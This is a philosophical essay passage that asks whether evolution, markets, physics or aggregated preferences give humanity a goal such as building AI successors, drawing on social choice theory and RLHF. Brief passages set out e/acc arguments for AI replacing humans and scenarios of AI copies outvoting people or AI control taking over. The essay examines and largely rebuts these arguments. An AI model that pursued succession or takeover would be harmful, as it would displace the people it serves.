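Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst and count how many are at least as good as the one that happened. If all outcomes are equally likely to begin with, then:

bits of optimisation = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

A process that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, while one that reaches any outcome in the better half scores 1 bit.

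The formula requires a ranking of outcomes, and a careless choice of ranking makes everything an optimiser. If you toss a coin 30 times, you get one of about a billion possible sequences. If you then declare that sequence the goal, you can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases that a good definition must handle. Yudkowsky answers that talk of a goal must shorten the description of what happens. Saying that a chess master will win meets this test because it predicts the end of a game whose moves nobody can foresee, whereas giving a goal to a coin that always lands heads adds nothing to "it always lands heads".

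The formula also needs a baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be without optimisation. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what counts as a random try, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution before comparing several measures. Unlike a shuffled pack of cards, the history of life has no obvious baseline.

The AI researcher Alex Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to reach a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, and still does so when disturbed. Builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a plan for a house would qualify, because if someone sneaked in at night and removed a wall, they would put it back the next day. Balls rolling around a billiard table don't qualify, because nudging one makes them all come to rest somewhere different. A tree qualifies because it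 keeps growing after losing a branch, even though no part of it controls the whole. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies only weakly, since a fence would stop it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is about prediction. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. One can work it out from physics, assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks, or take the intentional stance, which means supposing that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but anyone who knows chess can guess that it will avoid losing its rook.

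Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, in a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs and desires. One objection is that a lectern would then qualify, since we could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying it wants to. Dennett replies that everyone already knew it would stay put, so the desire adds no predictive power. A thermostat has a slightly better claim to beliefs, though they would have very little content. Nothing about the device makes them beliefs about heat in particular, because it could also control the water level in a tank.

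### Evolution can lower fitness

Evolution passes these tests on a small scale. In the nineteenth century, soot blackened the trees around Manchester, and birds ate the pale peppered moths that now stood out, until nearly all the moths there were dark. After Britain cleaned its air, pale moths became common again. Selection had made the moths match their surroundings again after a disturbance, and a biologist could have predicted this by treating the moths as if they wanted to hide.

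But matching tree bark is a goal for moths, not for life. The usual candidate for a general goal is fitness, the number of surviving offspring. A prisoner's dilemma shows that selection can reduce it. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, never meet the same partner twice, and have as many offspring as the two traders discussed earlier had gains: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for a cheat who meets a cooperator, who has none. If x is the share of cooperators, the average numbers of offspring are:

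Cooperators: 3x

Cheats: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Whole population: 1 + 3x − x²

| Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per cheat | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |

Cheats always have more offspring than cooperators, so once one cheat appears, cheats spread until no cooperators remain, and average fitness falls from 3 to 1. The result can differ if cooperators mostly meet one another, as they do in some groups.

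Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) covers only part of the change in average fitness, though people often take it to mean that selection always raises the average, and does so faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the animals in a population cooperate, the other half cheat, and the average number of offspring is 2.25. In the next generation only a third cooperate. If each type kept having as many offspring as before, the average would rise to 2.5, which is the rise Fisher's theorem describes. But both types have fewer offspring when there are more cheats, so the average falls to 1.89.

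This population is an optimising system by Flint's test, because it reliably reaches the state with the lowest average fitness, and any cooperators who then join it soon die out. The score on Yudkowsky's measure depends on how we rank the outcomes and which baseline we choose. Suppose there are 100 animals, all of which end up cheating. If we rank outcomes by average fitness, selection scores zero bits, since every other outcome would have been better. If we rank them by the number of cheats and treat all 101 possible numbers as equally likely, it scores 6.7 bits. If we keep that ranking but assume that each animal tosses a coin to decide whether to cheat, it scores 100 bits. Dennett's test is more helpful here. We can predict what happens by pretending that each animal wants offspring, but not by pretending that the population wants to flourish.

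### What a market maximises

Economists have proved that markets can do better than this. In a competitive equilibrium, supply equals demand for every good and nobody is large enough to influence prices. The first welfare theorem is that nobody in such an equilibrium could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. It assumes that everything people care about has a price and that everyone would always like a little more of something. This guarantee can hold even when one man owns nearly everything and the rest go hungry, and it fails if, for example, factories can pollute a river for free.

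In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose Ann owns 80 per cent of the wealth and Ben owns the other 20, they have the same tastes, and each one's utility is the logarithm of what they consume. Trade then leaves Ann with 80 of every 100 loaves. This split maximises the weighted sum if Ann's utility counts four times as much as Ben's. If their utilities counted equally, a split of 50 loaves each would maximise it.

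A market therefore has something like a goal, but the goal depends on who owns what. Nobody chose to count Ann four times, and if she lost half her wealth to Ben, the weights would change. If AI systems or their owners came to hold nearly all wealth, the market would still maximise a weighted sum, with nearly all the weight on them. Calling the result humanity's goal would mean accepting that each person's wishes count according to their wealth.

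Negishi's result also does not imply that an economy behaves like one rational person. Suppose Carl and Dina have £12 each. Carl always buys six loaves first and spends the rest on wine, while Dina always buys six bottles of wine first and spends the rest on bread.

| | Bread £2, wine £1 | Bread £1, wine £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | 6 loaves, 0 bottles | 6 loaves, 3 bottles |
| Dina | 3 loaves, 6 bottles | 0 loaves, 6 bottles |
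| Together | 9 loaves, 6 bottles | 6 loaves, 9 bottles |

Each person's choices are consistent, but their combined choices are not. When bread is expensive, they buy nine loaves and six bottles, although six loaves and nine bottles would have cost only £21 of their £24. When wine is expensive, they buy six loaves and nine bottles, although the first basket would now cost £21. A single shopper who liked having more of both could not consistently make both choices, because that would mean preferring each basket to the other.

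Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even if everyone in an economy is rational. Almost the only restrictions are that demand doesn't jump when prices change slightly, that doubling every price leaves demand unchanged, and that people spend exactly what they earn. An economy may therefore have several equilibria, and after a disturbance its prices may never return to the one they left. The theory doesn't guarantee the recovery that Flint's test requires.

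Many economists nevertheless went on modelling a whole economy as one "representative" consumer. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that nothing in the theory of individual choice justifies this practice, and that the model can mislead even when it fits the data. In some economies, the representative consumer's choices match total demand exactly, yet it prefers one of two situations when every real person prefers the other. A government that relied on the model could therefore make everyone worse off while believing that it was giving people what they wanted.

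These results show only that an economy need not act like one consumer. If everyone spent an extra pound in the same way, total demand would be as consistent as one person's. A market can also be excellent at thousands of particular tasks and still have no overall aim. When frost ruins Florida's oranges, for example, the price of orange juice goes up, some people switch to apple juice and growers in Brazil export more, without anyone organising it.

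### Moloch and cultural drift

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the best-known account of how competition harms the people who take part in it. He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. But a farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from its own waste, however many others have already done the same. All the farms therefore switch off their filters and earn nothing.

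Alexander thinks much of history works this way. When people compete over one thing, someone can usually get ahead by sacrificing something else that everyone values, and the rest must copy them or lose. He names the process Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. The name is memorable but risky because it suggests an enemy with plans, though Alexander knows that nobody on the lake wants it to be dirty. He lists four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. He fears that technology will weaken them. Because humanity fails to act as one, he hopes people will build a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

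Robin Hanson worries about nearly the opposite problem, that cultures now face too little selection. In his recent essays on cultural drift, he argues that the world once had many thousands of small, poor cultures, and those with ruinous customs starved, lost wars or copied their neighbours. Today most people belong to a few huge cultures that are rich and mostly at peace, so a bad custom can last for generations. Norms also change faster than ever. With little selection to correct the changes, Hanson expects many of them to be harmful, just as random changes to a working machine usually are.

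Hanson's main evidence for cultural drift is falling birth rates. South Korean women had an average of 0.72 children in 2023, and at that rate each generation is little more than a third the size of the last. Hanson expects modern culture to shrink until insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, replace it. But housing costs, contraception and better jobs for women, rather than drift, may account for much of the decline. Hanson also judges a culture by whether it lasts and grows, which is not the same as whether it is good for its members. A woman with one child and a job she loves may have the life she wants, even if her culture is shrinking.

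Alexander fears that selection is too strong, while Hanson fears that it is too weak. Both could be right about different parts of life, since firms go bankrupt every day but large cultures hardly ever die out. A drifting culture has no target, while selection moves a culture towards whatever spreads, which may be a custom that everyone would be glad to lose. Either way, we can't infer what a culture's members are trying to achieve from the direction in which it changes.

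### The appeal to thermodynamics

Some founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, think that physics supports building powerful AI as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter adapts when energy flows through it. (Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, also a physicist.) They infer that a future is much more likely if matter in it captures more useful energy and turns it into waste heat. Life does this, intelligent life does it better, and companies and states do it on a larger scale. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.

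They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the process. They have no particular loyalty to biological life and think intelligence must move to other materials to spread to the stars. They also claim there is no need to worry about unconscious machines taking over, because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic or evolutionary advantage. But an unconscious machine can use just as much energy as a conscious one.

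The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but not the conclusions e/acc draws from them. England's equation gives how likely a system is to end up in one state rather than another. The energy each state dissipates is only one of several factors, and the others depend on chemical details that nobody can calculate for a whole planet. The equation describes systems that receive energy from outside and can shed heat into their surroundings. The Earth is one, but the universe as a whole is not, since as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it to supply the energy.

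Even on Earth, dissipation doesn't explain much. Over time, a tree in a sunny field turns about as much sunlight into heat as bare soil does. Lifeless Mercury is much smaller than Earth but so close to the Sun that it absorbs and re-emits roughly as much solar energy in total. The universe also scores poorly on Flint's test. Almost all the ways to arrange its matter are a nearly uniform haze with no civilisations in it, so a universe drifting towards that haze is moving towards a vast target rather than a small one.

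Jezos and bayeslord also cite Fisher's theorem to argue that markets need as much variety as possible and that regulation reduces it. Variety helps when the best product wins and everyone copies it. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the difference between cooperators and cheats lowers average fitness, and a rule against cheating would raise it.

### Are humans for building AI?

Ginevra Lily Davis makes a more careful case in Arena Magazine, arguing that a thing can have a purpose without a designer. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts because that is why such beaks exist and what finches do with them. She thinks humanity might similarly have one cosmic purpose: "man evolved to mine the silicon".

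Davis explains why humans had to come first by imagining an "evolution fairy" who wants superintelligence because nothing would be better at surviving and copying itself. The fairy can't start with computers, since no blind process will line up billions of transistors. But carbon forms bonds stable enough to last and weak enough for lightning or sunlight to break, so it can produce simple life by trial and error. Life eventually becomes clever enough to purify silicon and build chips. Davis argues that digital minds could not exist without us, and that if they had somehow come first, they would have had no reason to create us.

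The story may be right about the order of events, but it does not show that humans have this function. Philosophers distinguish a thing's function from its other effects. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the standard account, which Larry Wright set out in 1973 and Ruth Millikan and others later developed, a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, and the noise played no part in their survival.

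The finch's beak passes this test, since birds whose beaks could crack the available seeds left more young. Humans fail it, because none of our ancestors had more children by building AI, and no earlier human species spread by mining silicon. Selection favoured hands and brains for uses such as making tools, finding food and getting on with neighbours. The ability to make chips is a by-product, just as noses hold up glasses well but did not evolve to do it. Davis's fairy hides this gap by letting a future benefit explain the past, which natural selection cannot do.

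Nothing suggests that humans were selected for building AI, but she would be right in a history where they had been. Suppose that superintelligences seeded planets with apes, that only some kinds of ape built new superintelligences, and that the machines sent out more of those kinds. After enough rounds, building AI would be the apes' purpose.

Davis could instead use Robert Cummins's 1975 theory that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of a larger system, regardless of how the part got there. Humans would then have the function of building AI within a system that can produce superintelligence. But this theory makes functions too easy to find. Humans also contribute to the spread of rats, the survival of malaria parasites and the warming of the atmosphere, and hardly anyone would call those the purpose of our species.

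Musk's comparison with a bootloader is weaker than the one with a beak. A bootloader's purpose is to start an operating system because a programmer wrote it to do that. Unless somebody made humans to start superintelligence, "bootloader" describes what people may turn out to do, not their purpose. Musk seems to have used the word in different ways. In April 2025, according to Arena Magazine, he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, which could be just a forecast. Only his later phrase "success condition" implies a purpose. Teslo thinks Musk has made peace with the prospect of succession.

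### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if humans had a real function, it would not settle what they should do. Davis discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example in which we discover that aliens bred humans for food. That would explain why we exist and what we are for, but nobody would feel obliged to be eaten. She accepts that a purpose must also be good before people can embrace it as the meaning of life, and calls this the most tenuous part of her case.

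Similarly, a tendency does not by itself create a duty. For most of history a large share of children died before growing up, and people were right to fight that with clean water and vaccines. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the point with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but instead explains that the universe wills her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things.

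Some accelerationists answer that resistance is pointless because the universe's tendency will prevail anyway. But *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so a tendency that people can choose to resist can't be very strong.

Davis's best reply to Hume does not rely on evolution. She argues that if anything really matters, this is a fact about the universe that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover. Far more intelligent minds would have a better chance of discovering it than we do, so we should build them. If nothing matters, we have lost nothing by trying. This avoids Hume's objection because it starts from what would be worth doing. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1996, when at 17 he called building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life". According to Davis, he changed his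 mind around 2005, after deciding there was no such fact for a machine to find.

Davis's bet has two weaknesses. A machine might discover what is good and not care, just as a swindler can know what honesty requires and still cheat. And even if nothing matters objectively, people could lose a great deal, as parents do when their child dies. Her argument is a good reason to want wiser minds, but it does not imply that they should replace us, since they could tell us what they found.

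An accelerationist might also say that values have to survive competition to do any good. A community of cooperators that ignores the prisoner's dilemma will not last long, however admirable it is. That is true, and probably the most useful lesson from evolution and markets, but it is a reason to change the rules of the competition rather than side with whoever is winning. The farms on Alexander's lake head for ruin only because each farm gains $299 a month by switching off its filter, so a $300 fine would be enough to keep the water clean.

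## Whether many people's preferences add up to one goal

Neither evolution nor the market has given humanity a purpose, but people's own preferences might. If nearly everyone wanted AI successors, a successionist could call succession humanity's goal without appealing to evolution or physics. That requires aggregation, or combining many people's preferences into one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to do this, shows that aggregation can fail even when everyone is honest, consistent and well informed.

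### Voting in a circle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each voter's preferences are consistent. For example, three people might be choosing between a future without AI successors, one in which humans and successors coexist, and one in which AI replaces humans.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
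| Nora | No successors | Coexistence | Replacement |
| Omar | Coexistence | Replacement | No successors |
| Petra | Replacement | No successors | Coexistence |

They vote on the futures two at a time.

| Vote | Winner | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| No successors or coexistence | No successors | Nora and Petra |
| Coexistence or replacement | Coexistence | Nora and Omar |
| Replacement or no successors | Replacement | Omar and Petra |

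Majority preferences among the three futures form a cycle, so the group has no favourite. The result depends on the order of voting. If the first vote is between no successors and coexistence, and the winner then faces replacement, replacement wins. If the first vote is between coexistence and replacement, and the winner then faces no successors, no successors wins. A chair who knew everyone's rankings could get any of the three futures by choosing the order of the votes.

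Majority votes do not always go in circles. One can place these futures on a line from least to most AI control, with coexistence in the middle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always gives a proper ranking if the number of voters is odd and everyone likes options less the further they lie from a personal favourite. The winner is then the middle voter's favourite. Petra breaks the pattern because she likes coexistence least, perhaps expecting it to become a slow and miserable replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to Black's pattern. But a real decision about succession would also cover how much land humans keep, which offices AIs may hold and how fast things change. When policies differ in several such ways, a suitable series of majority votes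 can usually lead from any policy to any other.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other method could do better than majority voting. He set five conditions that each look modest, and proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets them all when there are more than two options.

| Condition | What it requires | An escape that gives it up |
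|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever rankings people have | Vote by majority only where preferences fit Black's pattern |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a circle | Accept circles, or draw lots |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Follow a fixed ranking, such as a holy book's, whatever people want |
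| No dictator | Nobody's preferences prevail in every case | Let one person decide |
| Independence | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Give points for places in each person's ranking |

The last escape is the most popular in practice. With three options, the method named after Jean-Charles de Borda gives two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third. If three voters share Nora's ranking and two share Omar's, coexistence gets seven points, having no successors gets six and replacement gets two. If the two who agree with Omar then decide that replacement would be even worse than having no successors, having no successors rises to eight points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is better than coexistence.

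This also makes cheating easy. Those two voters could keep coexistence in front by still ranking "no successors" last, whatever they really thought. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to have voters grade each future as excellent, good, acceptable or terrible instead of ranking the futures. If the future with the highest median grade wins, the method meets suitably reworded versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. The method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "terrible", which is doubtful when some are thinking of human extinction and others of a missed chance to fill the galaxy with minds.

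Although people might happen to agree on a goal, Arrow's theorem rules out a method that would find a shared one whatever they thought. The political scientist William Riker and his followers concluded that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. The economist James Buchanan objected, in effect, that Arrow was wrong to expect a society's choices to form a consistent ranking, as an individual's should. If Buchanan is right, Arrow's theorem does not undermine democracy. But his defence doesn't help anyone who says that humanity wants successors, because it gives up the idea that society is a single chooser.

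### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The main positive result comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 considered how people rank gambles as well as outcomes. He made three assumptions:

1. Each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and so ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability.
2. Society's ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
3. Society follows unanimous preference. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society, and if some people prefer one and nobody objects, society prefers it too.

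It follows that the value of a future to society is a weighted sum of its utilities to individuals:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is her positive weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

By the third assumption, society's value for a gamble can depend only on the utilities it gives to individuals. A coin toss between two futures gives each person the average of her utilities for them, and it gives society the average of its two values. A rule that always preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to find several other proofs, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds a new one.

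The formula can break Condorcet's circle because it takes account of how much people like their second choices. In this table, each person's best future has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Nora's 0.8 for coexistence means she is indifferent between certain coexistence and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of no successors and a 20 per cent chance of replacement.

| Future | Nora | Omar | Petra | Sum with equal weights | Sum if Petra counts double |
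|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successors | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Coexistence | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Replacement | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

With equal weights coexistence wins, mainly because Nora likes it almost as much as her favourite. If Petra counts double, replacement wins. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weights are right. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018) that observers who judge on society's behalf may each arrive at different weights. Two fair-minded planners could therefore both use the sum as a formula and still disagree, so it is not yet a goal that humanity has.

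### Comparing one person with another

Even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until people's utility scales are made comparable. If Petra's utilities ran from 0 to 2, they would describe the same preferences, but a weight of 1 would have the effect that a weight of 2 has in the table. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone. That would probably be wrong if, say, Nora fears for her children and Petra is only curious about machines.

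Harsanyi suggested that an observer imagine having an equal chance of being each member of society, which would force the observer to compare those members' lives. But this requires a lot of empathy. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone could take on all the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, and taking on those of an AI would presumably be harder.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, which many economists reject. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that someone can notice, which could serve as a common unit. This seems workable, if rough, among humans. It would be risky with artificial minds, because a designer could build one that noticed a thousand steps where a human notices one, and it would then count for a thousand times as much.

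Amartya Sen questioned whether the numbers measure welfare at all. If someone prefers $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, the utility assigned to her rises more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. The second $500 might give her less pleasure than the first, or she might dislike risk, and her choices don't show which. *Lessons from economics* traces many mistakes to using "utility" for both a person's wellbeing and a number that represents her preferences.

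In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one and was not confusing it with an existing scale. Mongin and Pivato also think some critics go too far, because those critics showed that the numbers might not measure welfare and then wrote as if they had shown that the numbers don't. Even so, people should not get extra influence over humanity's future just because they enjoy risk.

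### Fair chances and different beliefs

In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption, that society should rank gambles as a person does. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two equally deserving citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If society is indifferent about who gets the good, Harsanyi's axioms imply that it must also be indifferent between these two options, since exactly one citizen gets the good either way. Most people think the coin toss is fairer.

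*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) showed how to allow for this by replacing the second assumption with weaker ones that include a preference for tossing the coin. The formula for social value can then multiply utilities as well as add them, as in U₁ + U₂ + U₁ × U₂. Giving the good to the first citizen produces utilities of 1 and 0, for a score of 1. Tossing the coin gives each citizen an expected utility of a half, for a score of 1.25. Harsanyi thought that a taste for artificial lotteries would lead to absurd policies. A lottery may be a fair way to allocate a kidney, but it seems a poor way to decide whether humanity survives.

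The theorem also fails when people disagree about facts, as they do about AI. Suppose that Grace wants superintelligence to remain a tool and Hugo wants it to take over. Building it lowers each person's utility by 0.1. Whoever gets their preferred outcome then gains 1, and the other loses 1. Grace is 90 per cent sure that it will remain a tool, and Hugo is 90 per cent sure that it will take over, so each expects a net gain of 0.7 and both vote to build it. But whichever outcome occurs, their combined utility falls by 0.2.

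If society weights them equally, it can't both follow their unanimous vote and maximise the sum, whatever probability it assigns to a takeover. In Mongin and Pivato's general version of the problem, society can't meet all of Harsanyi's conditions if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and everyone, society included, relies on their own probability estimates. The problem remains when people can hold a range of probabilities instead of one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that, under two unanimity conditions, society can then respect everyone's preferences only if they all share a single estimate.

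One solution is to combine people's values first and then apply the best available forecast. This overrules Grace and Hugo, which is defensible because people are better authorities on what they want than on what will happen. Under this approach, public support for building superintelligence is weak evidence of a shared goal, since some supporters expect it to serve humanity and others expect it to be humanity's successor.

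### Who gets counted

All these results take the list of people as given. Arrow fixed the list before anyone stated a preference, and Harsanyi's theorem, as Greaves presents it, concerns a fixed population. This assumption is usually safe for humans, because children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and often disagree with their parents. But a company can copy an AI in moments, along with whatever preferences it has trained into the original.

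Suppose one policy would give one unit of welfare to each of 8 billion people, and another would give one unit to each of 9 billion AI copies. If people and copies count equally, the second policy wins. With only 7 billion copies, the first would win, but the copies' maker could reverse the result by starting 2 billion more. Equal weighting therefore lets whoever makes the copies decide, even though it looks like the fairest possible rule. Shulman imagined emulations doubling every two weeks, and at that rate a million copies would outnumber humanity in about six months.

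Giving each copy less weight only raises the number needed to outvote humanity. If each counted for a thousandth of a person, their maker would need more than 8 trillion. Treating all identical copies as one voter works better, and Hendrycks's formula does something similar by splitting the credit for shared knowledge. But a maker could get around the one-voter rule by giving each copy a slightly different personality. If the copies were conscious, the rule would also treat the suffering of billions as no worse than the suffering of one.

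Separating votes from welfare would help. Parents consider a baby's interests without giving it a vote, and society could do the same for copies. That would protect elections but not Harsanyi's sum, in which 9 billion units still outweigh 8 billion. Protecting the sum requires someone to limit copying beforehand or decide that new minds can't displace existing ones merely by being numerous. Population ethics bears on whether creating new minds would be good, but someone has to decide whom to include before anyone can count. A vote can't settle that unless someone has already decided who may vote.

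### What people would want on reflection

Many people have never thought about succession, so their present preferences may be a poor guide. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want under better conditions. In his description, given in a LessWrong entry of the same name, people would know more, think faster, have spent longer growing up together, and be "more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky warned at the start of his 2004 text that it would soon be out of date.

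He meant "coherent" as a limit on what the AI may do. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later version, has the AI act only as far as most existing humans would want the same things after this imagined reflection. Nearly everyone might refuse to become paperclips, for example. Where people disagree, as they might always do about pizza toppings, the AI should leave options open. The proposal also answers the copying problem for now, because it counts only humans who already exist, though a conscious AI might reasonably object to being left out.

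If "most" means a bare majority, Nora, Omar and Petra could still vote in a circle, however long they reflected. If the AI acts only when more than two thirds of people agree, three futures can't form a circle, because nobody with a consistent ranking can hold more than two of the three preferences that make it up. But ruling out circles among a hundred futures takes more than 99 per cent agreement. The more futures the AI considers, the closer to unanimity people must come before it can safely act on their preferences.

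People's preferences may not come close to forming one goal, even after reflection. Reflection may remove mistakes without removing differences of value, and two people who start out agreeing may drift apart if they meet the same arguments in a different order. The result could also depend on how the AI imagines people growing up together, which its designers would have to choose. Successionists can claim that wiser humans would welcome their successors, and opponents can claim the reverse, but neither side can use this as evidence because nobody has worked out what wiser humans would want. Inaction isn't neutral when people disagree, because power may pass to machines anyway if the AI waits while firms and states go on competing.

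### The election inside AI training

Developers already aggregate preferences on a smaller scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a hidden ballot, because the training combines conflicting judgements into a single objective.

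A standard reward model combines people's preferences in a way that is close to a Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the model had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer any score, it would rank answers exactly by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

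It also inherits Borda's weaknesses. In the original circle, the three futures tie at three points each. The tie breaks if we add a fourth option, replacement by slightly different machines, which all three voters place just below ordinary replacement. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, ordinary replacement now gets six, coexistence five and no successors four. Replacement wins only because the list includes two versions of it. This is a practical problem because chatbots often produce near-duplicate answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone must still decide when two answers count as similar.

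A worse failure is that a reward model can give one answer a higher score even when everyone prefers the other. Researchers have proved that this can happen. A real reward model has to apply one formula to all answers rather than score each separately, and a formula that fits most comparisons can get others wrong. The failure violates unanimity, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), earlier researchers restored such guarantees by adapting a different voting rule.

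Simple comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If half the public prefers one answer and half the other, people may be nearly indifferent or bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that under some conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to tell these cases apart.

With a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, researchers look for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote, rather than forcing the answers into a ranking. For Nora, Omar and Petra, that means choosing each future with a probability of one third. Choosing at random is sensible for a chatbot, which can give a different answer tomorrow, but a society that drew "replacement" could not draw again. Other researchers train several models for groups with different values, or adapt one to each user. That works for essays and recipes, but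 people who want humanity to continue and people who don't can't both get the outcome they want.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Some critics think preferences are the wrong starting point for all these methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Peter is very rich, Paul is destitute, and the government could take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If they swapped fortunes, the same policy would take from the poor man and give to the rich one, but Paul would still be in favour and Peter against. A method based only on who prefers what has to treat the two cases alike, which is plainly wrong. Harsanyi's sum can distinguish them if people's utilities are comparable, because money does more for a poor man. But it too leaves out rights, except where people happen to care about them. For example, even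 if 99 per cent of humanity preferred replacement, they would have no right to kill the other 80 million people.

Preferences are also easy to influence. A company that wanted the public to accept succession could build charming AI companions, wait for a generation to grow up with them, and then hold a vote. Even if the voters were sincere and the count honest, the company would have chosen the result. Adding up preferences wouldn't reveal this influence, because it starts from whatever preferences people have when they vote.

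Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. Such standards don't require a single ranking of futures. A doctor and a patient who disagree about religion can still agree on what the doctor may do without asking. Similarly, Nora, Omar and Petra could agree that no AI may take control by force or deceive the people who supervise it, even if they never agree on who should inherit the Earth.

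## Whether a society, or humanity, can hold values of its own

People who disagree about the future still talk as though whole societies had values, saying that France values liberty or that humanity values knowledge. Successionists who promise that AI will carry on such values have to explain whose values they are.

### Three ways to value something together

"Society values privacy" can just mean that most of its members do. A pollster could find this out by asking people one at a time, and it might be true even if those people had never heard of each other.

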